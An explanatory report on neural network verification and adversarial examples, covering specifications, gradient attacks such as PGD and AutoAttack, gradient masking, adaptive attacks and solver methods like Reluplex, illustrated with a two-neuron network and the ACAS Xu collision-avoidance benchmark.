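# Adversarial examples and formally derived counterexamples: debugging, retraining and proof of correctness in neural networks

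## Neural networks, specifications and counterexamples

A neural network is a function from numbers to numbers whose constants are set by training rather than by a programmer. In an image classifier, the inputs are pixel values and the outputs are scores, one for each class. The class with the highest score is the network's label for the image. Training adjusts the constants until the network labels most of a finite set of examples correctly. Engineers then measure its accuracy on examples kept out of training. A network can do well on both sets and still give a badly wrong output on an input that nobody collected. In an aircraft or a medical device, one such error may matter more than the network's average accuracy.

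Neural network verification checks whether a network meets a specification, which fixes a set of allowed inputs and a condition that the output must meet on every one of them. An allowed input on which the output breaks the condition is a counterexample. One counterexample shows that the network violates the specification, but showing that the network meets it requires a mathematical proof covering all the allowed inputs. Meng, Bai and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, contrast verification with ordinary testing, which looks for faults by running the system. Verification usually requires more resources and a closer understanding of the system.

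The subject comes partly from formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves programs correct. In 2010 Pulina and Tacchella, in *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks*, studied a small network that predicts the position of an industrial robot's hand along one axis from the arm's six joint angles. They wanted to guarantee that every prediction would stay within the safe range, 35 centimetres either side of the centre. The network had three hidden neurons and a typical error of 2.4 centimetres, which they considered very satisfactory for such applications. But their tool found joint angles for which the prediction was more than 55 centimetres from the centre, and the tightest range it could prove was 57.5 centimetres either side. They then retrained the network on the tool's findings. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network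 Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2019) traces the idea further back, to a method that Zakrzewski proposed in 2001 for networks with one hidden layer.

Its other origin is in machine learning. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) used an optimisation procedure to search for tiny changes that would make a network misclassify images it had classified correctly. They found such a change for every sample they tried in every network they studied. The altered images, which they called adversarial examples, were hard to tell from the originals by eye. Separately trained networks misclassified many of the same images, so the errors were not specific to one training run.

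### ReLU networks

Most verification methods assume a ReLU network, as Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, note. Such a network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant, the bias. For a whole layer this is an affine map, Wz + b, where z is the list of incoming numbers, W the table of weights and b the list of biases. The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, then acts on each result separately:

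ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

The ReLU function leaves a positive number as it is and replaces a negative one with 0. Affine maps and ReLUs alternate through the network, and a last affine map produces the output. Without the ReLUs, the layers would reduce to a single affine map, and the network could represent only flat surfaces.

A ReLU is active when it outputs its input unchanged and inactive when it outputs 0. Once the state of every ReLU is fixed, the network's output is an affine function of its input. The graph of a ReLU network is therefore made of flat pieces joined at creases, with one piece for each combination of states that can occur.

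A network with two hidden neurons is enough to show this, and it will serve as the example throughout. It has one input x between −1 and 1 and one output:

y = 1 − 3·ReLU(x − 0.5) − 0.5·ReLU(−x)

| Input | ReLU(x − 0.5) | ReLU(−x) | Output y |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −1 ≤ x ≤ 0 | 0 | −x | 1 + 0.5x, rising from 0.5 to 1 |
| 0 ≤ x ≤ 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 ≤ x ≤ 1 | x − 0.5 | 0 | 2.5 − 3x, falling from 1 to −0.5 |

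The graph is flat at 1 between 0 and 0.5. To the left it slopes down to 0.5 at x = −1, and to the right it drops more steeply to −0.5 at x = 1. Two neurons have four combinations of states, but these two are never active together, since x cannot be both above 0.5 and below 0, so the graph has only three pieces.

This network is required to keep y above 0 for every x from −1 to 1, but the right-hand end of the graph shows that it fails. Checking a network by looking at its graph is possible with one input, but not with five or several hundred.

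### The form of a specification

Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2023), in *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*, write a property as a pair of sets, X for the inputs and Y for the outputs. The network f satisfies the property when

for all x in X, f(x) lies in Y.

They use "specification" only for a collection of such properties, but a tool can check each property separately, so the two words are interchangeable here. In the two-neuron example, X is the interval from −1 to 1 and Y is the set of positive numbers. A counterexample must lie in X, so x = 2 is not one, even though the output there is −3.5. The specification covers only inputs in X.

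Researchers have studied local robustness more than any other property. A classifier is locally robust if it gives all inputs close to a given image the same label as that image. Closeness usually means the largest change to any single pixel. With this measure, X is the set of images in which every pixel lies within a chosen distance ε of its value in the given image, and Y is the set of outputs in which the original label still has the highest score. An adversarial example is a counterexample to this property if it lies in X. Szegedy and colleagues did not fix ε but looked for the smallest change that would alter the label, so whether one of their images is a counterexample depends on the choice of ε.

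Definitions of "the original label" differ too. Szász and colleagues compare each nearby input with the label that the network gives to the central image, while Bunel and colleagues use the label from the training data. A network that gives the central image and every nearby input the same wrong label is therefore robust under the first definition but fails under the second, with the unaltered image as the counterexample.

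Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues (2019), in *A Formalization of Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, describe attacks and verification in the same terms. An attacker looks for an input that is admissible, is close enough to the original, and changes the network's behaviour in the intended way. A verifier tries to show that no input meets all three conditions. Both deal with one image at a time, and a proof for one image gives no guarantee for any other. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, also tried to prove global robustness, which covers every pair of nearby inputs, by running two copies of the network side by side. This doubles the number of ReLUs, and they could prove global robustness only for small networks.

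The other standard example comes from aviation, and Katz and colleagues made it the field's usual test case. ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers first kept its advice in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised doubts about memory on certified aircraft hardware. They then tried an array of 45 networks that together need less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLUs in six hidden layers and takes five inputs:

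- the distance to the other aircraft, called the intruder
- the direction in which the intruder lies
- the intruder's heading relative to the drone's own
- the speed of the drone
- the speed of the intruder

The previous advice and the time until the two aircraft lose their vertical separation determine which of the 45 networks is used. Each network outputs a score for each of five pieces of advice: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The system selects the advice with the lowest score.

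One of Katz and colleagues' ten properties concerns an intruder straight ahead and flying towards the drone. X contains the inputs with a distance between 1,500 and 1,800 feet, a direction within 0.06 radians of dead ahead, a relative heading of at least 3.10 radians (almost exactly opposite), and speeds of at least 980 and 960 feet per second. At those speeds the aircraft would cover the distance between them in less than a second. The property requires that "clear of conflict" not have the lowest score. It applies to 42 of the 45 networks. The three exceptions are the networks used when the previous advice was "clear of conflict" and at least 60 seconds remain before vertical separation is lost, presumably because "clear of conflict" can then be the right advice. A companion property covers a slower intruder ahead on the same heading.

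Bunel and colleagues put different properties in the same form by adding layers at the end of the network that turn its output into a single number, chosen so that the property holds exactly when this number is positive on the whole of X. Robustness requires the original label to beat every other label, so the number is the smallest of its leads over the others. The ACAS Xu property requires at least one other piece of advice to have a lower score than "clear of conflict", so the number is the largest of the four differences. The two-neuron example is already in this form. Verification then means checking whether the minimum of this number over X is positive. If it is, the property holds with that minimum as its margin. If the minimum is negative, the input that produces it is a counterexample.

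### Why passed tests do not add up to a proof

One failing x disproves a claim about all x in X, and anybody can confirm the failure by running the network on that x. Passing tests do not prove the claim. Bunel and colleagues quote the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's remark that "testing shows the presence, not the absence of bugs". In the two-neuron example, the inputs −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 0.8 all pass, but the property is false. More tests would help with this network but not in general. For any finite list of test inputs on a line, three ReLUs can create a dip between two neighbouring inputs, so that the network passes every test and still violates the property.

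A finite number of checks amounts to a proof only when combined with an argument that covers the points in between. For a linear model over a box of inputs, Boetius and colleagues point out that checking the corners suffices, because the worst case always occurs at a corner. A ReLU network is only piecewise linear, so its minimum can lie anywhere in the box. Katz and colleagues raise this problem with an earlier method that replaced the neighbourhood of an image with a finite set of points. The method's verdicts hold only on the assumption that no counterexample lies between those points.

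Running a very large number of tests is not enough either. Earlier certification work on collision avoidance used 1.5 million simulated encounters, which Katz and colleagues judge insufficient to rule out faults in a network with continuous inputs. For a 28-by-28-pixel image of a handwritten digit, testing every combination of just two values per pixel would take 2 to the power 784 runs, a number with more than 200 digits.

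Random sampling can support a statement about probability, as Pulina and Tacchella acknowledge, but a small probability of failure is a poor guide to what a deliberate search will find. Szegedy and colleagues measured the difference on a digit classifier with two hidden layers of 100 neurons each. They searched for the smallest change to each training image that would make the network misclassify it. These changes averaged 0.058 on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1. Random noise of size 0.1 caused no errors, and noise of size 0.3 caused errors on 5% of the images, so someone who tested the network with noise would have called it very robust.

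The same asymmetry shapes the rules of VNN-COMP, the yearly competition for verification tools, where ACAS Xu is still among the benchmarks. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) explain in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that the organisers generally do not know the right answer in advance. When two tools disagree, the one that claims a violation has to produce the input, and the organisers run the network on it. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150. These rules are sensible, but a tool that wrongly reports a property as proved escapes the penalty if no rival finds a counterexample.

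### "Sound" and "complete"

A verifier is a program that tries to prove that a property holds for all inputs in X or to find a counterexample. Many verifiers can also return "unknown". A falsifier only searches for counterexamples. It is usually much faster, but it cannot prove that none exist. Attacks that produce adversarial examples are falsifiers.

Soundness and completeness describe how far to trust such programs, and the rest of this report uses the definitions of Szász and colleagues. A program is sound if every property for which it returns "true" is true. It is complete if it returns "true" for every property that is true. Neither is useful alone, because a program that always returns "unknown" is sound and one that always returns "true" is complete.

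Szász and colleagues point out that an attack can be trivially complete. Suppose an attack returns "true", meaning safe, whenever it finds no counterexample. If the property is true, no counterexample exists, so the attack returns "true", as completeness requires. If the property is false but the search misses the counterexample, the attack still returns "true", which is wrong, so it is not sound.

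Boetius and colleagues describe the same attack in the opposite way, as sound but incomplete. They apply these words to the search for counterexamples, which is sound if what it reports comes from real inputs and complete if it finds a counterexample whenever one exists. They reserve the name "verifier" for a program that is both. Bunel and colleagues call a method unsound if it can only show that some false properties are false, which describes an attack. Katz and colleagues call their procedure sound because both of its answers, "a violation exists" and "none exists", are correct. These researchers do not disagree about what an attack can do. It is safest to check whether "sound" in a given paper refers to the report of a violation or to the report that there is none.

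A safety claim relies on the verifier being right when it reports that a property holds, so soundness, in the sense of Szász and colleagues, is essential. Completeness is more negotiable because it can require too much computation. Katz and colleagues proved that deciding properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known method is guaranteed to do it in polynomial time. Many verifiers therefore give up completeness and sometimes return "unknown", in which case the network may satisfy the property or have a counterexample that the verifier did not find.

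## How gradient attacks produce adversarial examples

Attacking a network uses the same machinery as training it. Both rely on a loss, a number that grows as the network's output gets worse. Training keeps the examples fixed and adjusts the weights to lower the loss, whereas an attack keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the input to raise it. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the attack on an input x with correct label y as an optimisation problem:

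maximise L(x + δ, y) over all δ in S

Here L is the loss, δ is the change to the input and S is the set of allowed changes. For local robustness, S contains every δ that changes each pixel by at most ε.

The usual loss for a classifier is cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability the network assigns to the correct label. The network computes its probabilities from the scores with the softmax formula, which raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of all the results.

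The attack then computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. For each pixel, the gradient gives the rate at which the loss changes as that pixel gets brighter. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients during training, computes this one in a single forward and backward pass through the network. The attack uses the gradient to take a step that should raise the loss. If the step leaves the allowed set, the attack replaces the input with the nearest allowed one, which is called projection. When the limit applies to each pixel separately, projection returns any pixel that has moved too far to its nearest allowed value.

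### One step or many

The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced, takes a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

Here ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss, and "sign" keeps only whether each entry is positive or negative. Every pixel therefore moves by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss.

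Goodfellow and colleagues derived the method from an argument about linear models. If a model has n inputs and weights of average size m, moving each input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign raises the output by ε·m·n. This change grows with the number of inputs, even though no single input moves further. Random noise raises the output through some inputs and lowers it through about as many others, so its effects mostly cancel. This fits Szegedy and colleagues' observation that a classifier withstood noise much larger than the changes that fooled it.

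For a linear model, the single step is the worst possible change for a given ε. One linear classifier told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%, which rose to 99% after a step of ε = 0.25 on pixel values between 0 and 1. For a neural network, the step only approximates the worst change, because the gradient at x describes only the flat piece on which x lies. It often works anyway. At the same ε, Goodfellow and colleagues used it to make a network related to ReLU networks misclassify 89.4% of digits.

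Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)))

Here α is the step size and Π is the projection. Like the fast gradient sign method, PGD searches for any error within ε rather than the smallest change that causes one. It usually starts from a random point in the allowed set, and the attacker can rerun it from others.

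Mądry and colleagues measured what the extra steps and restarts are worth. They attacked a digit classifier that they had trained to resist attacks, with ε = 0.3:

| Attack | Steps | Random starts | Accuracy under attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | – | 98.8% |
| Fast gradient sign | 1 | – | 95.6% |
| PGD | 40 | 1 | 93.2% |
| PGD | 100 | 1 | 91.8% |
| PGD | 40 | 20 | 90.4% |
| PGD | 100 | 20 | 89.3% |

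The network is the same in every row. The last column gives its robust accuracy, the share of test images that it still labels correctly after the attack. Since an attack can fail to find a counterexample that exists, this figure is an upper limit on the share of images that have none.

To test how much PGD could miss, Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times on each of several images. The runs ended at widely separated points, but the final losses were nearly equal, with no outliers. They conjectured that no gradient-based attack would do much better, but conceded that isolated points with a much higher loss might exist. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) created such points in *SoundnessBench* by training networks to misclassify chosen inputs and to resist attacks everywhere else nearby. They kept 206 of these planted counterexamples, all of which a stronger attack had failed to find.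 The clustering of losses that Mądry and colleagues observed therefore may not occur in networks trained differently.

### The attack on the two-neuron network

The two-neuron network must keep y above 0 for every x between −1 and 1, so an attack can use −y as its loss and try to lower y. Each step has size 0.1.

An attack that starts at x = 0 does not move, because the graph has a crease there and software conventionally takes the slope of a ReLU at 0 to be 0, which makes the gradient zero. An attack that starts at x = −0.1 moves left, because y falls in that direction. It reaches x = −1 after nine steps, and projection holds it there. The output at that point is 0.5, which is not a violation. From x = 0.6, y falls to the right, so the attack reaches a counterexample after three steps, at x = 0.9 with y = −0.2, and ends at x = 1 with y = −0.5.

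| Start | The attack moves | It ends at | Output y there | Share of random starts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −1 ≤ x < 0 | left | x = −1 | 0.5 | 1/2 |
| 0 ≤ x ≤ 0.5 | nowhere | its start | 1 | 1/4 |
| 0.5 < x ≤ 1 | right | x = 1 | −0.5 | 1/4 |

The left-hand end is a local minimum, where y is lower than at any nearby point but higher than at the other end of the interval. Larger steps do not help, because the gradient points left from every x below 0. The region from 0 to 0.5 is flat, so the gradient there does not show which way to move.

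A gradient attack from a uniformly random start succeeds with probability 1/4. Ten independent starts all fail with probability 0.75^10, or about 5.6%, and twenty all fail with probability 0.3%. The gradient steps help, because a random point alone is a counterexample with probability only 1/12. This is because y is 0 or less only when x is at least 5/6. These figures come from the graph, but for a real network nobody knows what share of starts would succeed, so ten failures could mean either bad luck or that the property holds.

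### The smallest change

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, asked a different question: what is the smallest change that makes the network choose a given wrong label t? Their attack minimises

D(x, x + δ) + c · f(x + δ)

D is the distance between the original and the altered image. In the main version of the attack it is the squared Euclidean distance, the sum of the squared changes to all pixels. The function f measures how far the network is from choosing t:

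f(x′) = max(highest score of any other label − score of t, −κ)

With κ = 0, f is positive while another label leads and 0 once t has caught up. A larger κ makes the attack continue until t leads by a margin of κ. The constant c sets the balance between reaching t and keeping the change small. The attack fails if c is too small and changes the image more than necessary if c is too large. Carlini and Wagner find a suitable c by binary search, and in their comparison of losses they ran 10,000 gradient steps for each value. They start from several random points near the image to reduce the risk of ending in a bad local minimum.

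On the two-neuron network, the smallest change from the original input x = 0 that gives a violation is 5/6. A successful PGD run goes past that point to x = 1, where the violation is largest. The Carlini–Wagner attack does no better than PGD in the flat region and also needs a lucky starting point.

Pixel values must stay within a valid range. Clipping them inside the loss can create flat spots, because changing a pixel far beyond the limit no longer affects the result. Carlini and Wagner instead write each pixel as ½(tanh(w) + 1), which always lies between 0 and 1, and optimise w.

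Carlini and Wagner also compared seven choices of the objective function f on handwritten digits. With a randomly chosen target label, cross-entropy always succeeded, but it needed changes about a quarter larger than the difference of scores did. Three functions computed from the probabilities succeeded only about half the time. When a network is very confident, its probabilities barely change when the input changes slightly, although its scores still do. The choice of f mattered against defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the probabilities produced by a first. Distillation had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but Carlini and Wagner found adversarial examples for every image they tried on distilled networks.

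### AutoAttack

By 2020 most researchers who proposed a defence tested it with PGD, using settings they chose themselves. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) traced many inflated robustness results to two of those settings, the fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss.

Auto-PGD, a version of projected gradient descent, begins with steps of 2ε and checks its progress at set checkpoints. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the highest loss found has stopped rising, it halves the step size and returns to the best point so far. The user sets only the number of steps.

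Cross-entropy fails because of rounding. Its gradient shrinks as the probability of the correct label approaches 1, and once the computer rounds that probability to 1, the gradient is exactly zero. Multiplying all of a network's scores by 1,000 can bring this about without changing a single label. Croce and Hein's alternative, the difference of logits ratio, is unaffected by such scaling ("logits" are the scores before softmax):

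DLR = −(score of the correct label − highest other score) / (highest score − third-highest score)

Multiplying every score by the same number scales the top and bottom of the fraction equally, so its value stays the same. One network for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, had an accuracy of 81.30% without any attack. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy reduced this only to 79.67%, but Auto-PGD with a version of the new loss that aims at particular wrong labels reduced it to 41.16%.

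AutoAttack runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as robust only if all four fail:

- Auto-PGD with cross-entropy
- Auto-PGD with the targeted DLR loss, aimed in turn at nine wrong labels
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that alters the label
- Square Attack, a random search that looks only at the scores and uses no gradients

Croce and Hein applied AutoAttack, which combines several attacks, to 49 networks from recent papers on defences. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the published figure for 48 of them, by more than 10 percentage points for 13 and by more than 30 for eight. Combining attacks matters because most of the component attacks failed badly on at least one network. On one network, the attack using the cross-entropy loss left an accuracy of 89.48%, while the one using the DLR loss left 0%. Croce and Hein recommended AutoAttack as the minimum test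 for a new defence, but did not regard it as the strongest possible attack.

### Gradient masking

A defence can also defeat gradient attacks by gradient masking, which makes the gradient useless but leaves the counterexamples in place. For example, if the two-neuron network first rounds x to the nearest tenth, its graph becomes a staircase with zero slope on every step, so PGD no longer moves from any starting point. However, x = 1 is still a counterexample, with y = −0.5.

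In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences accepted that year at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine were presented as resistant to attackers with full access to the network, and none came with a proof. Seven relied on masked gradients, and Athalye and colleagues broke six of these completely and one partly, within each defence's own limit on ε. The other two trained the network on adversarial examples.

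They found three ways in which the defences spoiled the gradient, and countered each:

| What the defence does | How the attack recovers a gradient |
| --- | --- |
| It includes an operation without a useful gradient, such as rounding | It runs the real operation forwards but substitutes a smooth approximation when computing the gradient |
| It alters the input or the network at random | It averages the gradient over many random draws |
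| It passes the input through a long loop of computations, in which gradients vanish or explode | It rewrites the input in terms of a new variable, so that it need not differentiate through the loop |

In the staircase example, the attacker can compute the gradient as if rounding left x unchanged. The gradient at x = 0.6 then points right again, and the attack reaches x = 1.

Athalye and colleagues also listed five warning signs of masking:

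- A one-step attack does better than an attack with many steps.
- An attack without access to the gradient does better than one with access.
- An attack with no limit on the size of the change still fails on some images.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where a gradient attack finds none.
- A larger ε does not raise the success rate.

*Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) showed that some masked networks pass all five checks. Researchers had begun to treat a network that showed none of these signs as free of masking, although Athalye and colleagues had warned that the list might not cover every case. Masking can also occur in networks without a defence. *Busting the Paper Ballot*, a 2025 paper on voting and adversarial machine learning, reports zero gradients in ordinary networks trained on voting data. Their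 predictions had become so confident that floating-point arithmetic rounded the gradient to zero, and a modified DLR loss restored it.

### Adaptive attacks

The techniques in the table above are adaptive attacks, meaning that the attacker studies a particular defence and designs the attack around it. After 2018, nearly all new defences came with an adaptive evaluation by their own designers. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) re-examined thirteen of these defences and circumvented them all, using only techniques that were already well known. The designers had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. Some had chosen a loss whose maximum was not necessarily an adversarial example, so even a perfect optimiser could have failed to find one.

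One of the thirteen replaces the ReLU with a function that keeps only the largest values in each layer and sets the rest to 0. Tiny changes in the input then make the output jump, which destroys the gradient. Its designers reported a robust accuracy of 52.4%. In Croce and Hein's tests, FAB found no adversarial examples against it, and the two Auto-PGD attacks lowered its accuracy to 32% and 40%. Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, lowered it the most, to 20%, which is consistent with the second warning sign.

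Tramèr and colleagues concluded that no single strategy would have broken every defence and that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. The second claim now looks doubtful. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) gave language models the code of published defences to break. One agent broke 13% of the real defences and a stronger model broke 21%. Those results are from March 2025, and language models have improved so much since then that the share is probably much higher now.

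Later studies have mostly repeated the pattern. *Keep It Real* (2025) tested defences that compress and reconstruct an image before classifying it. One had merely masked its gradients and failed against adaptive attacks, while another, which produces more realistic reconstructions, lost only a little accuracy. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes a persistent cycle over the decade in which adaptive attacks break new defences. Adversarial training has resisted attacks best, though it lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs and gives little protection against kinds of change not used in training.

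### The current standard

AutoAttack remains the default attack for evaluating robustness. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes it as the standard tool of RobustBench, the reference ranking of robust image classifiers. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) notes that good practice also includes adapting an attack to the defence and checking that each attack has converged.

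Attacks with the same name can differ in strength. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) compared 102 attacks under equal computing budgets and scored each by how close it came to the best result from all the attacks combined. On CIFAR-10, Auto-PGD scored 90.9% in one software library and 26% in another. Researchers also reduce the test to save computing time. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) omits FAB, uses a quarter of the test images and takes 40 steps instead of 100, and acknowledges that the attacks fail on some borderline images as a result.

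In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) make the most substantial criticism, which is that RobustBench ranks networks at one value of ε, although a network that leads at that value may trail at a larger one. When they varied ε using Euclidean distance, 17 of 20 CIFAR-10 networks moved by at least five places in the ranking. They propose running several attacks that search for the smallest successful change, then plotting robust accuracy against ε. They tested their combination of attacks on 13 networks that they had not used to choose it. It matched or beat AutoAttack on 12 of them when changes were measured by Euclidean distance, and on 10 when they were measured by the largest change to any pixel.

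Their method also lets the user get a tighter estimate by using more computation, which AutoAttack's fixed settings do not allow. But the estimate is only an upper bound on the smallest change that works, because each attack returns one working change and a smaller one may exist. Scionis and colleagues can therefore measure the gap only to the best result of the attacks in their own pool.

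## How a solver derives a counterexample from a verification query

A gradient attack on the two-neuron network fails from three quarters of its starting points because it uses only the slope at its current point. A solver considers the whole interval. It receives a verification query, which is a list of constraints that describe the network, the allowed inputs and the violation, and searches for numbers that satisfy all of them at once. If it finds such numbers, it returns SAT, for "satisfiable", together with the numbers, which are called a satisfying assignment. SAT means that a violating input exists. If the solver proves that no such numbers exist, it returns UNSAT.

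### Writing the query

Each neuron gets two variables, z for the number that enters its ReLU and a for the number that leaves it. For the two-neuron network, which must keep y above 0, the query is:

| Part of the query | Constraints |
| --- | --- |
| Allowed inputs | −1 ≤ x ≤ 1 |
| Affine map into the neurons | z₁ = x − 0.5 and z₂ = −x |
| ReLUs | a₁ = max(0, z₁) and a₂ = max(0, z₂) |
| Affine map to the output | y = 1 − 3a₁ − 0.5a₂ |
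| Negated property | y ≤ 0 |

The last row negates the property the engineer wants, so that any solution is a violation. VNN-COMP specification files contain only this negated form. A tool proves a property by showing that the constraints in the file have no solution (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

Negating a property swaps "and" with "or". The ACAS Xu property for a head-on intruder holds if any of the other four advisories scores lower than "clear of conflict", so its negation is four inequalities that must all hold. Robustness requires the original label to outscore every other label, so a violation needs only one other label to score at least as high. For a classifier with ten labels, the solver can treat this as nine separate queries, and the image is robust only if all nine are UNSAT. A few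 added neurons can instead combine the alternatives into a single output. Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz (2019) do this in *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification* and regard the extra neurons as negligible.

Every constraint in the table is linear except the ReLUs. Without the ReLU row, the query would be a linear program, which standard software solves quickly even when it is large. The methods differ mainly in how they handle the ReLUs.

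### ReLUs as integer constraints

A mixed-integer program consists of linear constraints in which some variables may take only whole-number values. To write a ReLU in this form, the verifier first needs a lower bound l and an upper bound u on z that hold for every allowed input. If l is negative and u is positive, the ReLU could be in either state. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, then replace a = max(0, z) with

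a ≥ 0
a ≥ z
a ≤ u·δ
a ≤ z − l(1 − δ)

where δ is either 0 or 1. With δ = 1, the last line becomes a ≤ z. Together with a ≥ z this forces a = z, so the ReLU is active. With δ = 0, the third line becomes a ≤ 0, which forces a = 0, and the ReLU is inactive. In each case the remaining upper limit on a has no effect, because z never leaves the range from l to u.

In the two-neuron network, z₁ lies between −1.5 and 0.5, so the upper limits on a₁ are a₁ ≤ 0.5δ₁ and a₁ ≤ x − 0.5 + 1.5(1 − δ₁).

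If l is at least 0, the ReLU is always active and the verifier can write a = z. If u is at most 0, the verifier can write a = 0. Neither case needs a δ. Tjeng and colleagues found that a large fraction of ReLUs were fixed this way, which helped them verify networks with more than 100,000 ReLUs.

The choice of bounds greatly affects the running time. Katz and colleagues had earlier used a mixed-integer encoding with one very large constant in place of l and u. They gave eight simple, satisfiable queries about ACAS Xu networks to the commercial solver Gurobi, which solved three in about a second each and timed out on the other five after four hours. Their method, Reluplex, solved all eight in between 2 and 93 seconds. But when Tjeng and colleagues compared Reluplex with their tighter mixed-integer encoding, theirs was 100 to 1,000 times faster at finding the smallest adversarial change. Gurobi's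 failures were therefore due more to the loose encoding than to mixed-integer programming. In another test, when Tjeng and colleagues computed l and u for all possible images instead of only those near the image in question, the average time per image rose from 3.5 to 58 seconds.

### Case splitting

Once the state of every ReLU is fixed, only linear constraints remain, so a solver could solve one linear program for each combination of states. However, 300 ReLUs have 2^300 combinations, so practical solvers split a ReLU into its two cases only when they have to.

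*Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual procedure. The verifier replaces the ReLU constraints with some linear constraints that follow from them, such as a ≥ 0 and a ≥ z, and passes the resulting linear program to a solver. If the linear program has no solution, neither does the full query, and the answer is UNSAT. If the solver finds a solution that also satisfies the ReLU constraints, the answer is SAT. Otherwise the verifier picks a ReLU, makes one copy of the query in which it is active and another in which it is inactive, and repeats the procedure on each.

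For the two-neuron network, the linear program might return x = 0, a₁ = 1/3, a₂ = 0 and y = 0. These values satisfy all the linear constraints. However, z₁ is −0.5 at this point, so a₁ should be 0. The verifier splits on neuron 1:

- If neuron 1 is inactive, a₁ = 0 and y = 1 − 0.5a₂. Since a₂ is at most 1, y is at least 0.5, which contradicts y ≤ 0. This case has no solution.
- If neuron 1 is active, x is at least 0.5 and a₁ = x − 0.5. Neuron 2 must then be inactive, because −x is negative. The output is y = 2.5 − 3x, which is 0 or less when x is at least 5/6. Every x from 5/6 to 1 is a solution.

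One split was enough, even though two neurons have four combinations of states. The same happens in larger networks, because fixing one ReLU narrows the range of others and often fixes them too. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs settled the rest.

### How Reluplex postpones the splits

Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs. Simplex keeps a current value for every variable. These values satisfy the equations, but some may lie outside their permitted ranges. The algorithm repairs one out-of-range variable at a time by changing another variable on which it depends. If none of those variables can move in the direction needed, the linear program has no solution.

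Katz and colleagues' idea was to treat the ReLUs just as leniently. The two variables of a ReLU may temporarily disagree, and Reluplex repairs the disagreement when it gets to it. On the two-neuron network it could proceed like this:

| Step | x | z₁ | a₁ | z₂ | a₂ | y | What is still wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | y is above 0 |
| Raise a₁ until y is 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | a₁ is not ReLU(z₁) |
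| Raise z₁ to equal a₁, which moves x | 5/6 | 1/3 | 1/3 | −5/6 | 0 | 0 | nothing |

This run finds a counterexample without any split. In the last step, Reluplex could instead have lowered a₁ to 0, which would have put y back at 1, and the same two repairs could then have alternated forever. To prevent this, Reluplex counts the repairs to each ReLU and splits on that ReLU when the count reaches a threshold, which Katz and colleagues set at five.

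If a branch has no solution, Reluplex undoes the split that led there and tries the other state. Sometimes it can undo several splits at once. For example, if a contradiction appears after eight nested splits but follows from the fifth, Reluplex can drop the sixth, seventh and eighth together.

General-purpose solvers did much worse than Reluplex on the eight test queries. Katz and colleagues tried four SMT solvers, programs that combine true-or-false reasoning with arithmetic, and wrote each ReLU as "if z ≥ 0 then z, else 0". Two of them solved none within four hours, and the other two solved two each. Katz and colleagues attributed this to the solvers' lack of direct support for ReLUs and their use of exact arithmetic, which is slower than the floating-point arithmetic in Reluplex.

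### Reading off and replaying the counterexample

A satisfying assignment contains a value for every variable in the query, but the counterexample is only the input value, which is x = 5/6 in the run above. The other values are the solver's predictions of what the network will compute on that input.

A counterexample is simpler to check than an UNSAT result, because running the network on the input shows whether the output violates the property. This check does not depend on how the solver found the input, so a bug in the solver cannot make a false counterexample pass.

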